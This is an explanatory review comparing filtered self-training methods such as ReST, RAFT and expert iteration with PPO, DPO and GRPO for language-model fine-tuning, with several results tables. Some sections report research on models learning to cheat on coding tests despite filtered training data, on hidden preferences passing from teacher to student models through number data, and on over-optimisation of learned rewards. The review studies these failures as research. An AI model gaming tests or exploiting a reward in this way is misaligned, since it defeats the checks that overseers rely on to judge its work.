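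Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. In a common shortcut called LoRA, developers freeze the model's weights and train a small addition to them. A setting called the rank limits how complex that addition can be. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64, but a preference for dolphins didn't transfer at all. The effect faded at high ranks and disappeared when the team trained all the weights.

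It also depended on the system prompt. The table shows how often rank-32 students mentioned wolves after training on numbers from a teacher with a strong preference for wolves. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%.

| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen's default prompt | Tested with an empty prompt | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
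| Empty | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

The effects were strongest when the two prompts matched. Nief and colleagues conclude that this is a fragile way to transmit a trait. Their evidence for open models is strong, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service fine-tunes models, so they can't show that the same explanation holds for GPT-4.1.

The experiment resembles self-training in that teacher and student start from the same weights, but it requires the two to differ. In the first round of ordinary filtered self-training they don't, because the model trains on its own samples under the same prompt. ReST-EM creates a difference from the second round on, when the improved model writes the data and the base model trains on it. A quirk acquired in the first round could then survive in solutions that the verifier accepts. However, unlike the teacher in the experiment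 with cats, the improved model has not deliberately been given a trait to pass on. If Nief and colleagues are right, the risk is greatest for developers who use LoRA, as Dou and colleagues did for Re-ReST.

### Bad reasoning behind good answers

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* describes an experiment closer to filtered self-training. Its task was to write short programs that came with tests, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by cheating, for example by returning the wrong result for that one input. The team prepared the data in three steps:

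1. Sample programs from GPT-4o-mini with a system prompt that told it to pass the tests even if it had to cheat.
2. Remove all the programs that cheat.
3. Fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on the rest, without that system prompt.

In step 2 the team chose honest programs from ten samples per problem, filtered out any remaining cheats and inspected the result by hand, which left 146 examples. The trained model nevertheless cheated significantly more often on new problems of the same kind than it had before training. Cheating fell when the team kept the original system prompt during training.

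The likely cause is the reasoning the model wrote before each program. In the final set, 50% of the reasoning traces mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% identified one as wrong. Some traces discussed cheating before arriving at an honest solution. Filtering selected for honest solutions, but the training loss also covered the reasoning that preceded them.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can increase cheating. Suppose that on 5% of problems the model originally thinks about passing the tests, and that it cheats on 30% of those, or 1.5% of all problems. After training, it thinks about passing the tests on 32% of problems and cheats on 15% of those. It is now less likely to cheat when it thinks about the tests, but it cheats on 4.8% of all problems. If a model began by thinking about the tests on 60% of problems and cheating on half of those, reaching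 the same rates after training would reduce its cheating from 30% of all problems to 4.8%.

Results with other models fit this pattern. The team trained them on GPT-4o-mini's honest programs, and cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often before training. Each model cheated more when trained without the original system prompt than with it. Subliminal learning should be weak between different base models, so the visible content of the reasoning probably explains part of the effect.

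One reader of the post suspected that some cheats had survived the filter. The team replied that it had also found the effect in a multiple-choice version, which needed no judge to recognise a cheat. Another reader pointed out that the filter makes training differ from testing, since the model never sees a cheat in training but can produce one in the test. The post claims that training on honest programs without the system prompt caused nearly as much cheating as normal training on cheats. That comparison is misleading, because the normal training kept the prompt that asked for cheating, so the model could learn to cheat only when told to.

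The most useful missing test would be to train on the programs without the reasoning. If cheating still rose, the reasoning couldn't be the whole cause. The team agreed this test would be valuable. They also say the effect is almost certainly not why today's leading models cheat, and that they have confirmed it only for this coding task and its multiple-choice version.

The result applies to methods that give the model extra text while sampling and remove it before training, as STaR does with its hints. A reasoning trace can still show signs of a hint after the developer deletes the hint. The result doesn't apply directly to ReST and RAFT, which sample and train under the same prompt.

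Relabelling carries this risk for the same reason, because it always changes the prompt between sampling and training. HIR's version seems fairly safe, since the model writes every answer while trying to be correct. The risk is greater when a developer samples under many instructions. For example, an output written for a harmful request might turn out harmless. A truthful new label would then pair it with an ordinary request, and the model would be trained on any harmful intentions in its reasoning. Inoculation prompting changes the prompt in the opposite direction, by adding a request for the unwanted behaviour before training. Developers who relabel can reduce the risk by scoring the reasoning as well as the result, and by testing the trained model for the behaviour the original instruction asked for.

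## Comparison with reinforcement learning from a learned preference reward

Some of the methods above have outperformed PPO. ReST earned more reward on translation, HIR got more answers right on reasoning tasks, and people preferred Chain of Hindsight's summaries and dialogue. But in all three experiments, PPO was the baseline for a rival method and performed weakly. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) had less reason to favour one method, because *AlpacaFarm* proposed a test bed rather than a training method.

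### One test for several methods

Dubois and colleagues started every method from the same model, LLaMA 7B fine-tuned on 10,000 instructions with example answers. For each of another 10,000 instructions, they sampled two answers from this model and paid crowdworkers to choose the better one. A reward model trained on these choices could score answers to 20,000 further instructions. In a cheaper version, they had OpenAI's models make the choices and flipped a quarter of those training labels at random to imitate human inconsistency.

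The table shows how often judges preferred each method's answers to those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, on 805 test instructions:

| Method | Use of the feedback | Simulated labels and judges | Human labels and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Reward model, online training | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| DPO | Pairs, without a reward model | 46.8% | Not tested |
| Best-of-1024 sampling | Reward model picks an answer at test time | 45.0% | 50.7% |
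| Expert iteration | One round of fine-tuning on best-of-N samples | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Starting model | None | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME | Fine-tuning on the preferred answer in each pair | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| Quark, top group only | Fine-tuning on the highest-scoring samples, with a KL penalty | 35.6% | Not tested |
| Binary reward conditioning | Fine-tuning on both answers, each with a good or bad token | 32.4% | Not tested |

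(The standard errors are between 1.6 and 1.8 points.)

Expert iteration is the filtered self-training method in this table. With human labels, it gained 1.4 points over the starting model, which is within the noise, while PPO gained 10.8. The reward model doesn't explain the small gain, since using it to pick the best of 16 samples at test time scored 51%. A model that fitted those samples perfectly, and did as well on new instructions, would score the same. One round of fine-tuning captured about a fifth of best-of-16's gain over the starting model. In the simulated version, it captured about three fifths of best-of-1024's gain, so it is uncertain how much of the gain fine-tuning loses.

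Binary reward conditioning is the closest method here to HIR, and it did worse than no further training. The Quark result is weaker evidence about relabelling because Dubois and colleagues trained only on the top group and discarded old samples, which made Quark another filtering method. Quark's reward rose during training, but its win rate didn't.

Binary FeedME and reward conditioning had a weak training signal. Keeping the better of two samples is best-of-2 selection, which moves a policy by at most 0.19 nats even if the model fits the data perfectly. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, this limit drops to about 0.04 nats. Best-of-16 selection can move it by up to 1.8 nats. A reward model makes this stronger selection possible because it can rank sixteen answers to an instruction that no person has labelled.

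Dubois and colleagues conclude that a separate reward model may be important. Their own DPO result counts against this, since DPO tied with PPO using the same preference pairs and no separate reward model. Unlike binary FeedME, DPO also lowers the probability of the rejected answer.

PPO's lead is also partly due to the length of its answers. The starting model's answers averaged 278 characters, expert iteration's 458 and PPO's 683, and the crowdworkers preferred the longer of two answers 62% of the time. They even preferred PPO's 7B model to ChatGPT, which had been told to keep its answers short. In a similar test without that limit, ChatGPT beat text-davinci-003 in 89% of comparisons, while the PPO model beat it in 44%. Longer answers weren't always more accurate. When asked who made Berlin, the PPO model wrote a paragraph that wrongly called Otto von Bismarck the city's mayor.

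### RAFT's contrary result

Dong and colleagues found the opposite ranking when they compared RAFT with PPO. They also used LLaMA 7B, this time fine-tuned on the preferred answers in a public set of 112,000 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. Their reward model had 3 billion parameters and matched held-out human choices 75% of the time.

| Model | Average reward | Perplexity on preferred human-labelled answers | Average length |
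|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.77 | 3.78 | 145 |
| PPO, KL coefficient 0.1 | 2.08 | 4.16 | 128 |
| PPO, KL coefficient 0.05 | 2.16 | 4.47 | 125 |
| RAFT, best of 8 | 2.14 | 3.92 | 146 |
| RAFT, best of 32 | 2.29 | 4.03 | 156 |

Seven people then compared answers to 100 prompts without knowing which model wrote them. They preferred RAFT with 32 samples to the more tightly restrained PPO model by 66 to 14, with 20 ties. They also preferred it to the other PPO model by 44 to 32, with 24 ties, but chance could easily produce that margin. RAFT's answers were also longer than PPO's, the opposite of the result in AlpacaFarm.

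RAFT had two advantages that expert iteration lacked. It ran for 10 to 18 rounds instead of one, so most of its training samples came from an already improved policy. Its PPO baseline was also at a disadvantage, because Dong and colleagues trained it with LoRA to fit it into memory, while RAFT updated all the model's weights. They tried three KL coefficients and two learning rates for PPO but otherwise kept most of a software package's defaults. Dubois and colleagues, by contrast, changed how their PPO code normalised advantages and started the value network from the reward model, which they found worked much better than starting it from the fine-tuned policy.

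The two experiments are therefore compatible. One round of filtering performs much worse than a carefully tuned PPO run, but many rounds can match or beat a constrained PPO run. Neither experiment compares many rounds of filtering with carefully tuned PPO.

### Fresh samples and rejected outputs

The methods in these experiments differ in several ways. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) tried to separate two of them: whether a method draws new samples from the current policy, and whether it lowers the probability of bad outputs. PPO does both. Standard DPO lowers the probability of bad outputs but uses fixed data. ReST and RAFT draw new samples but only raise probabilities, and fine-tuning on the preferred half of fixed pairs does neither.

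How much either feature helped depended on how often the starting model already produced good outputs. Tajwar and colleagues trained models on two artificial preferences, one for the shortest possible answer and one for an answer of about average length. The starting model rarely wrote very short answers, and when these were preferred, PPO did better with small batches of new samples than with large batches that became outdated as training continued. Batch size made little difference when the preference was for average-length answers, which were already common.

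They found the same pattern for the value of making bad outputs less likely. DPO produced much shorter answers than fine-tuning on preferred answers when the goal was short answers, but the two methods gave similar results when the gowas answers of average length. A version of DPO that also drew new samples did best on the short-answer tasks, ahead of PPO.

Human preferences resemble the short-answer task in this respect, because people tend to favour answers longer than the starting model's usual ones. Experiments scored by a reward model were consistent with this. On AlpacaFarm data with the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, training on newer samples led to higher reward with both a simple policy gradient and reward-weighted regression, which never trains the model to make an output less likely. With the larger Mistral 7B and another dataset, DPO increased reward far more than fine-tuning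 on the preferred answers.

A toy calculation shows why dropping bad outputs can be weaker than pushing them down. Suppose answers A and B are equally good and C is bad, so the ideal policy gives A and B about 50% each and C 0.1%. A model with limited capacity has to choose between two imperfect policies:

| Policy | A | B | C | KL from ideal to policy | KL from policy to ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
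| Spread out | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| Concentrated | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.61 | 0.64 |

Supervised training on fixed samples minimises the first divergence, so it favours the spread-out policy, which gives the bad answer a fifth of the time. KL-penalised reinforcement learning minimises the second and favours the concentrated policy, which is usually right but almost never gives answer B. Tajwar and colleagues call these behaviours mode-covering and mode-seeking. They also prove that supervised methods become mode-seeking when they keep sampling from the current policy. RAFT samples new batches frequently, so it should behave more like reinforcement learning than ReST does during long training on one batch.

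In the short-answer task, reusing each sample for a second gradient step improved best-of-N training, but taking many more steps per sample made it worse. PPO could take eight steps per sample without harm, probably because its clipping stops old samples from pulling the policy back towards the earlier policy that generated them.

Lowering the probability of rejected answers can make answers that nobody has judged more likely. This happened when the team trained Pythia with DPO, and the probability of the preferred answers fell along with that of the rejected ones. Filtered training can also indirectly affect unseen outputs, but its loss directly raises the probability only of answers that the scorer has accepted.

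Filtering also ignores differences between accepted scores, while PPO uses them, which gives PPO more information when the scores are accurate and more noise when they aren't. Dong and colleagues point out that changing the scale of the rewards doesn't affect their ranking. None of these experiments changes only whether the method uses score differences, so the contribution of this factor is unclear.

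More recent work has focused on fresh samples. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) compares sampling from a policy that is updated constantly, occasionally or never, on mathematics and ordinary instructions. Occasional updates worked about as well as constant ones, and both were much better than none. This is encouraging for methods that sample in rounds, although the paper tests DPO and GRPO, not filtering. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) adds that preference training on the model's new samples still depends on what the model can produce. Fresh sampling therefore reduces the coverage problem but does not remove it.

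### Is filtering less prone to exploiting the reward model?

Reward hacking can lead to over-optimisation, where the measured reward keeps rising while people's opinion of the outputs falls. Dong and colleagues suggest that RAFT is more resistant to this, partly because developers can monitor the samples it selects.

In their data, RAFT with eight samples and PPO with the lower KL coefficient earned nearly equal rewards, 2.14 and 2.16, but perplexity on the dataset's preferred answers rose by 0.69 for PPO and only 0.14 for RAFT. RAFT therefore moved less far from those answers for nearly the same reward. This advantage appeared only once the reward passed about 1.85, and PPO may be better when a developer wants only a slight change. Perplexity doesn't measure whether the new answers are good, and the human raters never compared these two models.

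Filtering can also over-optimise a learned reward. As Dubois and colleagues optimised harder in AlpacaFarm, the win rates of PPO, best-of-N sampling and expert iteration all rose and then fell. PPO peaked after 40 to 80 of its 390 planned steps. Best-of-N peaked at about 16 samples, so a developer who filtered 1,024 samples per instruction would have generated 64 times as many samples for training data that people liked no better.

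Noisy labels caused most of this effect. When a single GPT-4 prompt supplied consistent labels, win rates kept rising and best-of-1024 did much better than PPO. The decline in win rates appeared when the team flipped 25% of the labels, but not at 17.5%. A developer may therefore gain more from less noisy preference labels than from replacing PPO with a filter.

Comparisons at equal KL divergence exist for best-of-N sampling, though not for training on its results. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model as the true judge and trained smaller ones to imitate it. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that the true reward followed

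$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha' - \beta' \log d)$$

where the constants depend on the reward model and the method. Reinforcement learning used much more divergence than best-of-N to reach the same reward, and it also took more divergence to go wrong. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare how hard two methods have optimised. A policy can move a long way in directions that have nothing to do with the reward.

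One round of best-of-N selection can move a policy only a limited distance, however badly the reward model errs, but these limits add up over rounds. Ten perfectly fitted rounds of best-of-32 selection amount to picking the best of $32^{10}$ samples, which allows a KL divergence of about 34 nats from the starting policy. Real training moves the policy less than this, but filtering still seems safer mainly because developers stop early. Dong and colleagues also tried subtracting a KL penalty from the reward before ranking. Raising the penalty's coefficient from 0 to 0.1 kept the policy closer to its starting point and lowered the reward from 2.14 to 2.03, with almost no effect on perplexity.

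### The dispute over online training

It is puzzling that online reinforcement learning helps at all when the reward is learned from a fixed set of comparisons. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) makes the puzzle precise. All of the reward model's information about human preferences comes from the comparisons, and training the model can lose some of that information but not add any. Sampling from the policy adds no human judgements either, because the reward model labels the samples. By this argument, DPO, which learns directly from the comparisons, should do at least as well as online reinforcement learning.

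DPO treats $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as a reward, so each policy corresponds to one reward function. Swamy and colleagues prove that fitting a reward model and then finding its best policy gives the same result as fitting the policy directly, if the reward model can represent exactly the reward functions that correspond to policies and optimisation is perfect. With a reference policy, the proof also requires that the model can represent the best policy.

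In practice, the two routes gave different results. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts and used DPO for both routes, so the optimiser couldn't explain the difference. The offline version trained on human comparisons. The online version drew 25 summaries per post, ranked them with a reward model, and trained on the best and worst as a pair. The online version clearly won with GPT-4o as the judge, even though its reward model was trained on the same comparisons from the same starting model. The gap stayed at 10 to 12 points with smaller fractions of the training data.

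They explain this by the difference between judging and generating. To judge routes through a maze, a reward model only has to check whether each route reached the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to pick the right turn in every cell. If the simpler function takes fewer examples to learn, a reward model will learn more from the same comparisons than a policy will. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are best for some simple reward, rather than all policies.

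Two experiments tested this theory's prediction that the online advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as generating. In one, the task was to write a two-word summary, so generating was nearly as easy as judging. In the other, the reward was word overlap with a particular human summary, which a judge can't measure without knowing that summary. Online training added about one point at most in the first case and nothing in the second. Reward models much smaller than the policy also picked summaries about as well as larger ones, which fits the theory.

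*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) challenges part of this account, the claim that DPO's built-in reward generalises poorly because the model has to learn to generate good answers as well as recognise them. Suppose training doubles the probability of a correct answer from one in a million to two in a million, and halves that of a wrong answer from 1% to 0.5%. With $\beta = 0.1$, their rewards become +0.07 and −0.07 respectively. The model ranks the two answers correctly but will almost never write the correct one. The paper proves that such a model can rank answers well even if its chance of generating a correct one grows by no more than a constant factor. It attributes the poor generalisation to a heavier reliance on superficial features of the tokens.

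This weakens the explanation for why an ordinary reward model judges better than DPO's implicit one, but not the observation that it does. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) offers a different explanation, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation. RLHF and DPO both reach the ideal policy if the model can represent it. Otherwise, RLHF still finds the best policy available, while DPO may not, and online DPO can't close the gap. Swamy and colleagues expect the advantage of online training to disappear with enough data, whereas under this theory a gap between RLHF and DPO can remain. The summarisation data don't show which is right, because the gap hadn't begun to close at the largest dataset available.

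The filtering methods ReST and RAFT keep the reward model. If Swamy and colleagues are right about where the advantage comes from, these methods should share it, because they too learn from the policy's own samples, scored by a simple reward model. Binary FeedME and reward conditioning discard the reward model, so they should lack the advantage. AlpacaFarm's ranking of these methods fits that prediction, but its tie between PPO and offline DPO doesn't.

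### What each method costs

RAFT's clearest advantage over PPO is that it needs less memory. It can sample, score and fine-tune in separate stages, with one model loaded at a time, while PPO keeps all four of its models loaded. Dong and colleagues couldn't run PPO with a 7B reward model on eight 48 GB GPUs, even with LoRA, though RAFT could have used a reward model of that size.

Filtering doesn't always save time, because it discards most of what it generates. These sample counts follow from the published settings:

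| Experiment | Method | Outputs sampled | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues, eight A100 processors | PPO, up to its best point | 20,000 to 41,000 | Under 2 hours |
| Dubois and colleagues, eight A100 processors | Expert iteration, best of 16 | 320,000 | 4 to 5 hours |
| Dong and colleagues, eight A40 processors | PPO with LoRA, fastest setting | Not reported | 8.7 hours |
| Dong and colleagues, eight A40 processors | RAFT, best of 8 | 246,000 to 295,000 | 5 hours |
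| Dong and colleagues, eight A40 processors | RAFT, best of 32 | 655,000 to 786,000 | 7 hours |

In AlpacaFarm, expert iteration needed at least eight times as many samples as PPO and gave a worse model. RAFT was faster than PPO in the other experiment, where neither method stopped early. Filtering can also use software built purely for fast generation, which may make it more competitive with PPO on newer systems. DPO took under 3 hours on half of the AlpacaFarm machine and needed no sampling during training. DPO is therefore as natural an alternative as filtering for a developer who wants to avoid PPO's complexity, and it did better in AlpacaFarm's simulated test.

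These times exclude tuning. RAFT has three main settings: the batch size, the number of samples per prompt and the temperature. PPO has many more, and good values don't transfer easily. For example, Dubois and colleagues settled on a KL coefficient of 0.02 with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones. Developers also have to evaluate the model repeatedly during PPO training to find when it starts to over-optimise. With filtering, they can also check the selected data for faults such as RAFT's stray emoji.

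### Filtering in released models

Developers have mostly combined filtering with preference training. OpenAI's FeedME, an early example, fine-tuned models on outputs that human labellers had rated 7 out of 7. According to Dubois and colleagues, text-davinci-003 was the only model in OpenAI's instruct series trained with PPO, and text-davinci-002 already worked so well that some people questioned whether reinforcement learning mattered. AlpacaFarm's binary FeedME is a much weaker filter than the original because it keeps the better answer in every pair, even when both are poor. Its low score is therefore weak evidence about OpenAI's method.

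*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta trained its chat models with filtering first and PPO afterwards. The team trained five successive versions. For the first four, it sampled several answers per prompt and fine-tuned on the one that the reward model scored highest. It ran PPO only for the fifth, starting from the model fine-tuned on filtered answers. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated all the samples, including those used to train the smaller models. The third version got worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming verse, after training only on samples from the previous version, so the team brought back the best samples from all earlier versions.

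For Llama 3, Meta replaced PPO with DPO but kept using a reward model to filter sampled answers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Dubey, Jauhri and colleagues, 2024) describes six rounds of training. In each round, the latest model typically wrote 10 to 30 answers per prompt, and a reward model picked the best. The team fine-tuned on these answers and other data, then ran DPO on human comparisons. The filtered answers gave the model good examples to imitate, and DPO lowered the probability of answers that people had rejected.

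*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoning model fine-tuned on filtered samples between two stages of reinforcement learning. The team sampled from the model after the first stage and kept about 600,000 reasoning examples. They added about 200,000 examples of other kinds, such as writing and factual questions, and fine-tuned the base model on the whole set. The final stage used checkable rewards for reasoning and learned preference rewards for general requests. The team used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

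## Comparison with reinforcement learning when answers can be checked

When a program can check the answers, a verifier replaces the preference model. Every method in a comparison can then use the same reward, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so differences in the results come from the training algorithms and their settings. Because these tests don't use a learned reward model, they can't show which method works better for human preferences, where results depend heavily on how much a policy exploits the reward model's errors.

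### An early result in favour of filtering

Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on GSM8K, the set of school word problems. They compared three methods:

- **Expert iteration.** They drew 96 solutions per question, removed the wrong ones and the duplicates, and fine-tuned the pre-trained model on the rest. They repeated this until accuracy on held-out questions stopped rising, which took two rounds.
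- **PPO.** They gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and sampled four solutions per question at a time.
- **Return-conditioned training.** They labelled each step of a solution "good" or "bad", depending on how often a trained model reached the right answer from there. At test time they asked for good steps. Of the three methods, this is the closest to HIR.

| Training | 7B, one attempt | 13B, one attempt | 7B, pass@96 | 13B, pass@96 |
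|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on human solutions | 41% | 48% | 72% | 84% |
| The same, then expert iteration | 48% | 53% | 80% | 88% |
| The same, then PPO | 44% | 51% | 77% | 85% |
| Return-conditioned training | 45% | 51% | 73% | 83% |

Expert iteration did best, but it beat PPO by only 2 to 4 points. When the team left out the human solutions, PPO was ahead by a point on GSM8K, while expert iteration was ahead by 14 and 18 points on SVAMP, another set of word problems. PPO reached its best accuracy on GSM8K after about 60,000 samples, and expert iteration used roughly ten times as many. Both still took about a day to train, because PPO's memory needs slowed its sampling. In the runs without human solutions, expert iteration with only four samples per question needed no more samples than PPO and lost only a few points.

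Return-conditioned training failed to teach the model what the labels meant, a problem that relabelling is prone to. After a "bad" label, the model often wrote a valid step and went on to the right answer. An even mix of good and bad steps gave the worst results, and a larger share of good steps improved them.

Havrilla and colleagues think the methods performed so similarly because none of them explored much. Each algorithm trained on solutions the pre-trained model could already produce, so they all learned from similar text. Their pass@96 figures support this. Stopping supervised fine-tuning halfway lowered single-attempt accuracy from 41% to 36% but raised pass@96 from 72% to 76%, so about half of expert iteration's apparent gain in pass@96 comes from comparing it with an overtrained baseline.

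The problems were short, and the models were weak by current standards. The PPO runs also used LoRA rather than training all the weights. The experiment is good evidence that filtering could match PPO on school mathematics in 2024, but it doesn't include GRPO, which has since become the usual choice for training on checkable answers.

### Filtering with fresh samples comes close to GRPO

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) ran the comparison with GRPO on a much larger scale in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. In each iteration they drew 1,024 mathematics problems from a collection of about 860,000, sampled four solutions to each from the current model, and updated the model. Their version of RAFT trains on every solution that a verifier marks correct.

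They also tested an extension, RAFT++, which borrows PPO's clipped ratio. It maximises

$$\min\big[\rho_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\big]$$

for each token of an accepted solution, where $\rho_t$ is again the token's new probability divided by its probability when sampled. This is PPO's objective with an advantage of 1 for accepted outputs and 0 for rejected ones. "Reinforce" in the table is the basic policy gradient, with a reward of +1 or −1 and no value network or group average:

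| Training | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| DPO with new samples each round | 48.8% | Not reported |
| Reinforce | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

(Each figure is an average over three mathematics benchmarks.)

RAFT++ comes within a point of GRPO on both models without training on wrong answers. Plain RAFT trails GRPO by 4.0 and 2.5 points, so the claim that filtering competes with GRPO depends largely on the clipped ratio in RAFT++. With the ratio but no clipping, the method did worse than plain RAFT, which Xiong and colleagues attribute to rare but very large updates. Qin and Springenberg also limit their version of this ratio.

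The filtering method RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but its progress slowed after about 100 iterations and GRPO overtook it. This happened mainly because the model trained with RAFT++ was producing fewer different solutions. The entropy of its policy had dropped sharply, meaning that it put nearly all its probability on a few next tokens. Raising the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28, which lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster, kept the entropy steadier and improved the later stages of training.

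### The argument that GRPO is filtered fine-tuning

The results are so close that the two methods may be nearly the same. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only* that they are, given two assumptions researchers usually make when applying reinforcement learning to language models.

The first assumption is that the state is just the text so far, and an action changes it only by adding one token. The second is that the reward comes only at the end, and every token of the output gets an equal share of it. Under these assumptions, they say, writing an answer amounts to picking one answer from a huge list, and the problem no longer has the step-by-step structure that reinforcement learning was designed for.

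They then simplify GRPO's objective:

1. Leave out the KL penalty, which other researchers have found to have little effect.
2. Assume that the ratios $\rho_t$ stay within the clipping range.
3. Take the advantage out of the sum over tokens, since it is the same for all of them.
4. Split the group of $G$ outputs into right and wrong ones.

What remains, with $|o_i|$ as the length of output $i$, is

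$$\frac{1}{G}\left[\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{right}} \frac{A^+}{|o_i|}\sum_t \rho_{i,t} \;+\; \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{wrong}} \frac{A^-}{|o_i|}\sum_t \rho_{i,t}\right]$$

At the start of an update, the gradient of $\rho_{i,t}$ is the gradient of the token's log-probability. The sum over right answers is therefore supervised fine-tuning on filtered outputs, with a weight on each output, and the sum over wrong answers is supervised fine-tuning on those answers with negative weights.

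The weights follow from GRPO's definition of the advantage. If a share $p$ of the group is right, then

$$A^+ = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A^- = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

If one of eight answers is right, it gets a weight of +2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38. If seven are right, each gets +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. Ignoring differences in answer length, the right answers' weights add up to 2.65 in both cases. Plain filtering would give the easier problem seven times as much weight, because it supplies seven examples instead of one.

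Samineni and colleagues report that filtered fine-tuning matched GRPO on GSM8K and on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. But this version of filtered fine-tuning also trained on wrong answers, by lowering their probability, and drew its samples from the current policy. ReST, RAFT and rejection-sampling fine-tuning never train on wrong answers, and a single round of filtering doesn't sample from the current policy as it changes. The equivalence is algebraically correct, but it applies to a broader method than what is usually called filtering.

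The derivation also has limited relevance to reinforcement learning in general. Every language model satisfies the first assumption, but splitting the reward equally across tokens is a design choice in GRPO. PPO's value network can give each token a different advantage, so the derivation doesn't apply to PPO. The assumption about clipping also fails once a policy has moved far from the one that generated the samples, which is when the choice between old and new samples matters most.

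Samineni and colleagues also conclude that the GRPO formula may explain why models trained with it tend to write longer and longer answers. Because the formula divides by the answer's length, $|o_i|$, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 100 tokens gets, so the model can reduce the penalty per token by writing more. Some researchers instead read the longer answers as a sign that the models have learned to think for longer. The division can't be the whole explanation, because in the experiment described next, GRPO used a version of the loss without it and answers still grew longer.

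### A controlled comparison on a counting task

Chaudhry tested whether filtering can match GRPO when it gets the same problems and the same verifier. This is the counting task described earlier, in which a model applies filters and operations to a range of whole numbers. The model was Qwen3-4B-Base, trained with LoRA, and the training sets were small:

- **Easy:** 100 problems that the untrained model solved at least six times out of eight.
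- **Mixed:** 33 easy, 33 medium and 34 hard problems.
- **Curated:** the 73 mixed problems that the untrained model had solved between one and seven times out of eight.

For filtering, Chaudhry drew 192 samples per problem from the untrained model in a single round and trained on all the correct ones. GRPO ran for 300 steps, each with eight new samples for each of eight problems, for a total of 19,200 samples. Filtering used the same number on the easy and mixed sets, but 14,016 on the curated set.

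The tuning favoured filtering. Chaudhry tried nine combinations of learning rate and training length for each of its three problem sets, 27 runs in all, while GRPO used a single recipe from earlier work. Each main result is an average over three runs with different random seeds:

| Training | Accuracy, most probable answer | Accuracy, random samples | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 42.5% | 98.0% |
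| Filtering, easy | 65.9% | 53.5% | 94.0% |
| Filtering, mixed | 69.6% | 54.4% | 96.3% |
| Filtering, curated | 66.9% | 51.2% | 95.3% |
| Filtering, curated, three rounds | 70.1% | 58.5% | 96.7% |
| GRPO, easy | 74.3% | 70.1% | 95.7% |
| GRPO, mixed | 78.8% | 77.1% | 96.3% |
| GRPO, curated | 77.8% | 76.3% | 96.7% |
| GRPO, reward for format only | 63.7% | 60.3% | 94.0% |

(The first column is greedy decoding on 300 test problems. The last column covers 100 of them. The format-only row is a single run.)

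GRPO led by 8.4 points on the easy problems, 9.2 on the mixed ones and 10.9 on the curated ones. Chaudhry registered the curated comparison before training and added the other two after seeing the test results. On the mixed and curated problems, the gaps were much larger than the differences between seeds. The size of the gap on the easy problems is less certain because GRPO's three runs ranged from 70.0% to 77.7%, but the lowest still beat all three filtered runs.

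GRPO's answers were also longer, and Chaudhry counted any answer that reached the limit of 4,352 tokens as wrong. If all the filtered models' cut-off answers counted as right and all of GRPO's still counted as wrong, GRPO would lead by 6.0 to 7.8 points. The experiment also included a harder test with longer chains of operations. GRPO's runs hit the limit on about 20% to 55% of the problems in that test, and Chaudhry draws no conclusion from it.

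Most of the gain came from hard problems. The untrained model solved 29.0% of them, and the filtered models solved between 23.3% and 29.7%. GRPO solved 40.7% when trained on easy problems, 52.7% when trained on curated ones and 58.0% when trained on mixed ones. On easy test problems, all the methods scored between 92% and 97%.

Filtering improved accuracy on random samples by 9 to 12 points, but this gain may have little to do with reasoning. A control run of GRPO rewarded the model for finishing and stating an answer, right or wrong, and this alone raised accuracy by 18 points. The same control scored 93.2% on GSM8K, matching the models that GRPO rewarded for correct answers. But a random reward lowered accuracy on the counting task to 47.7%.

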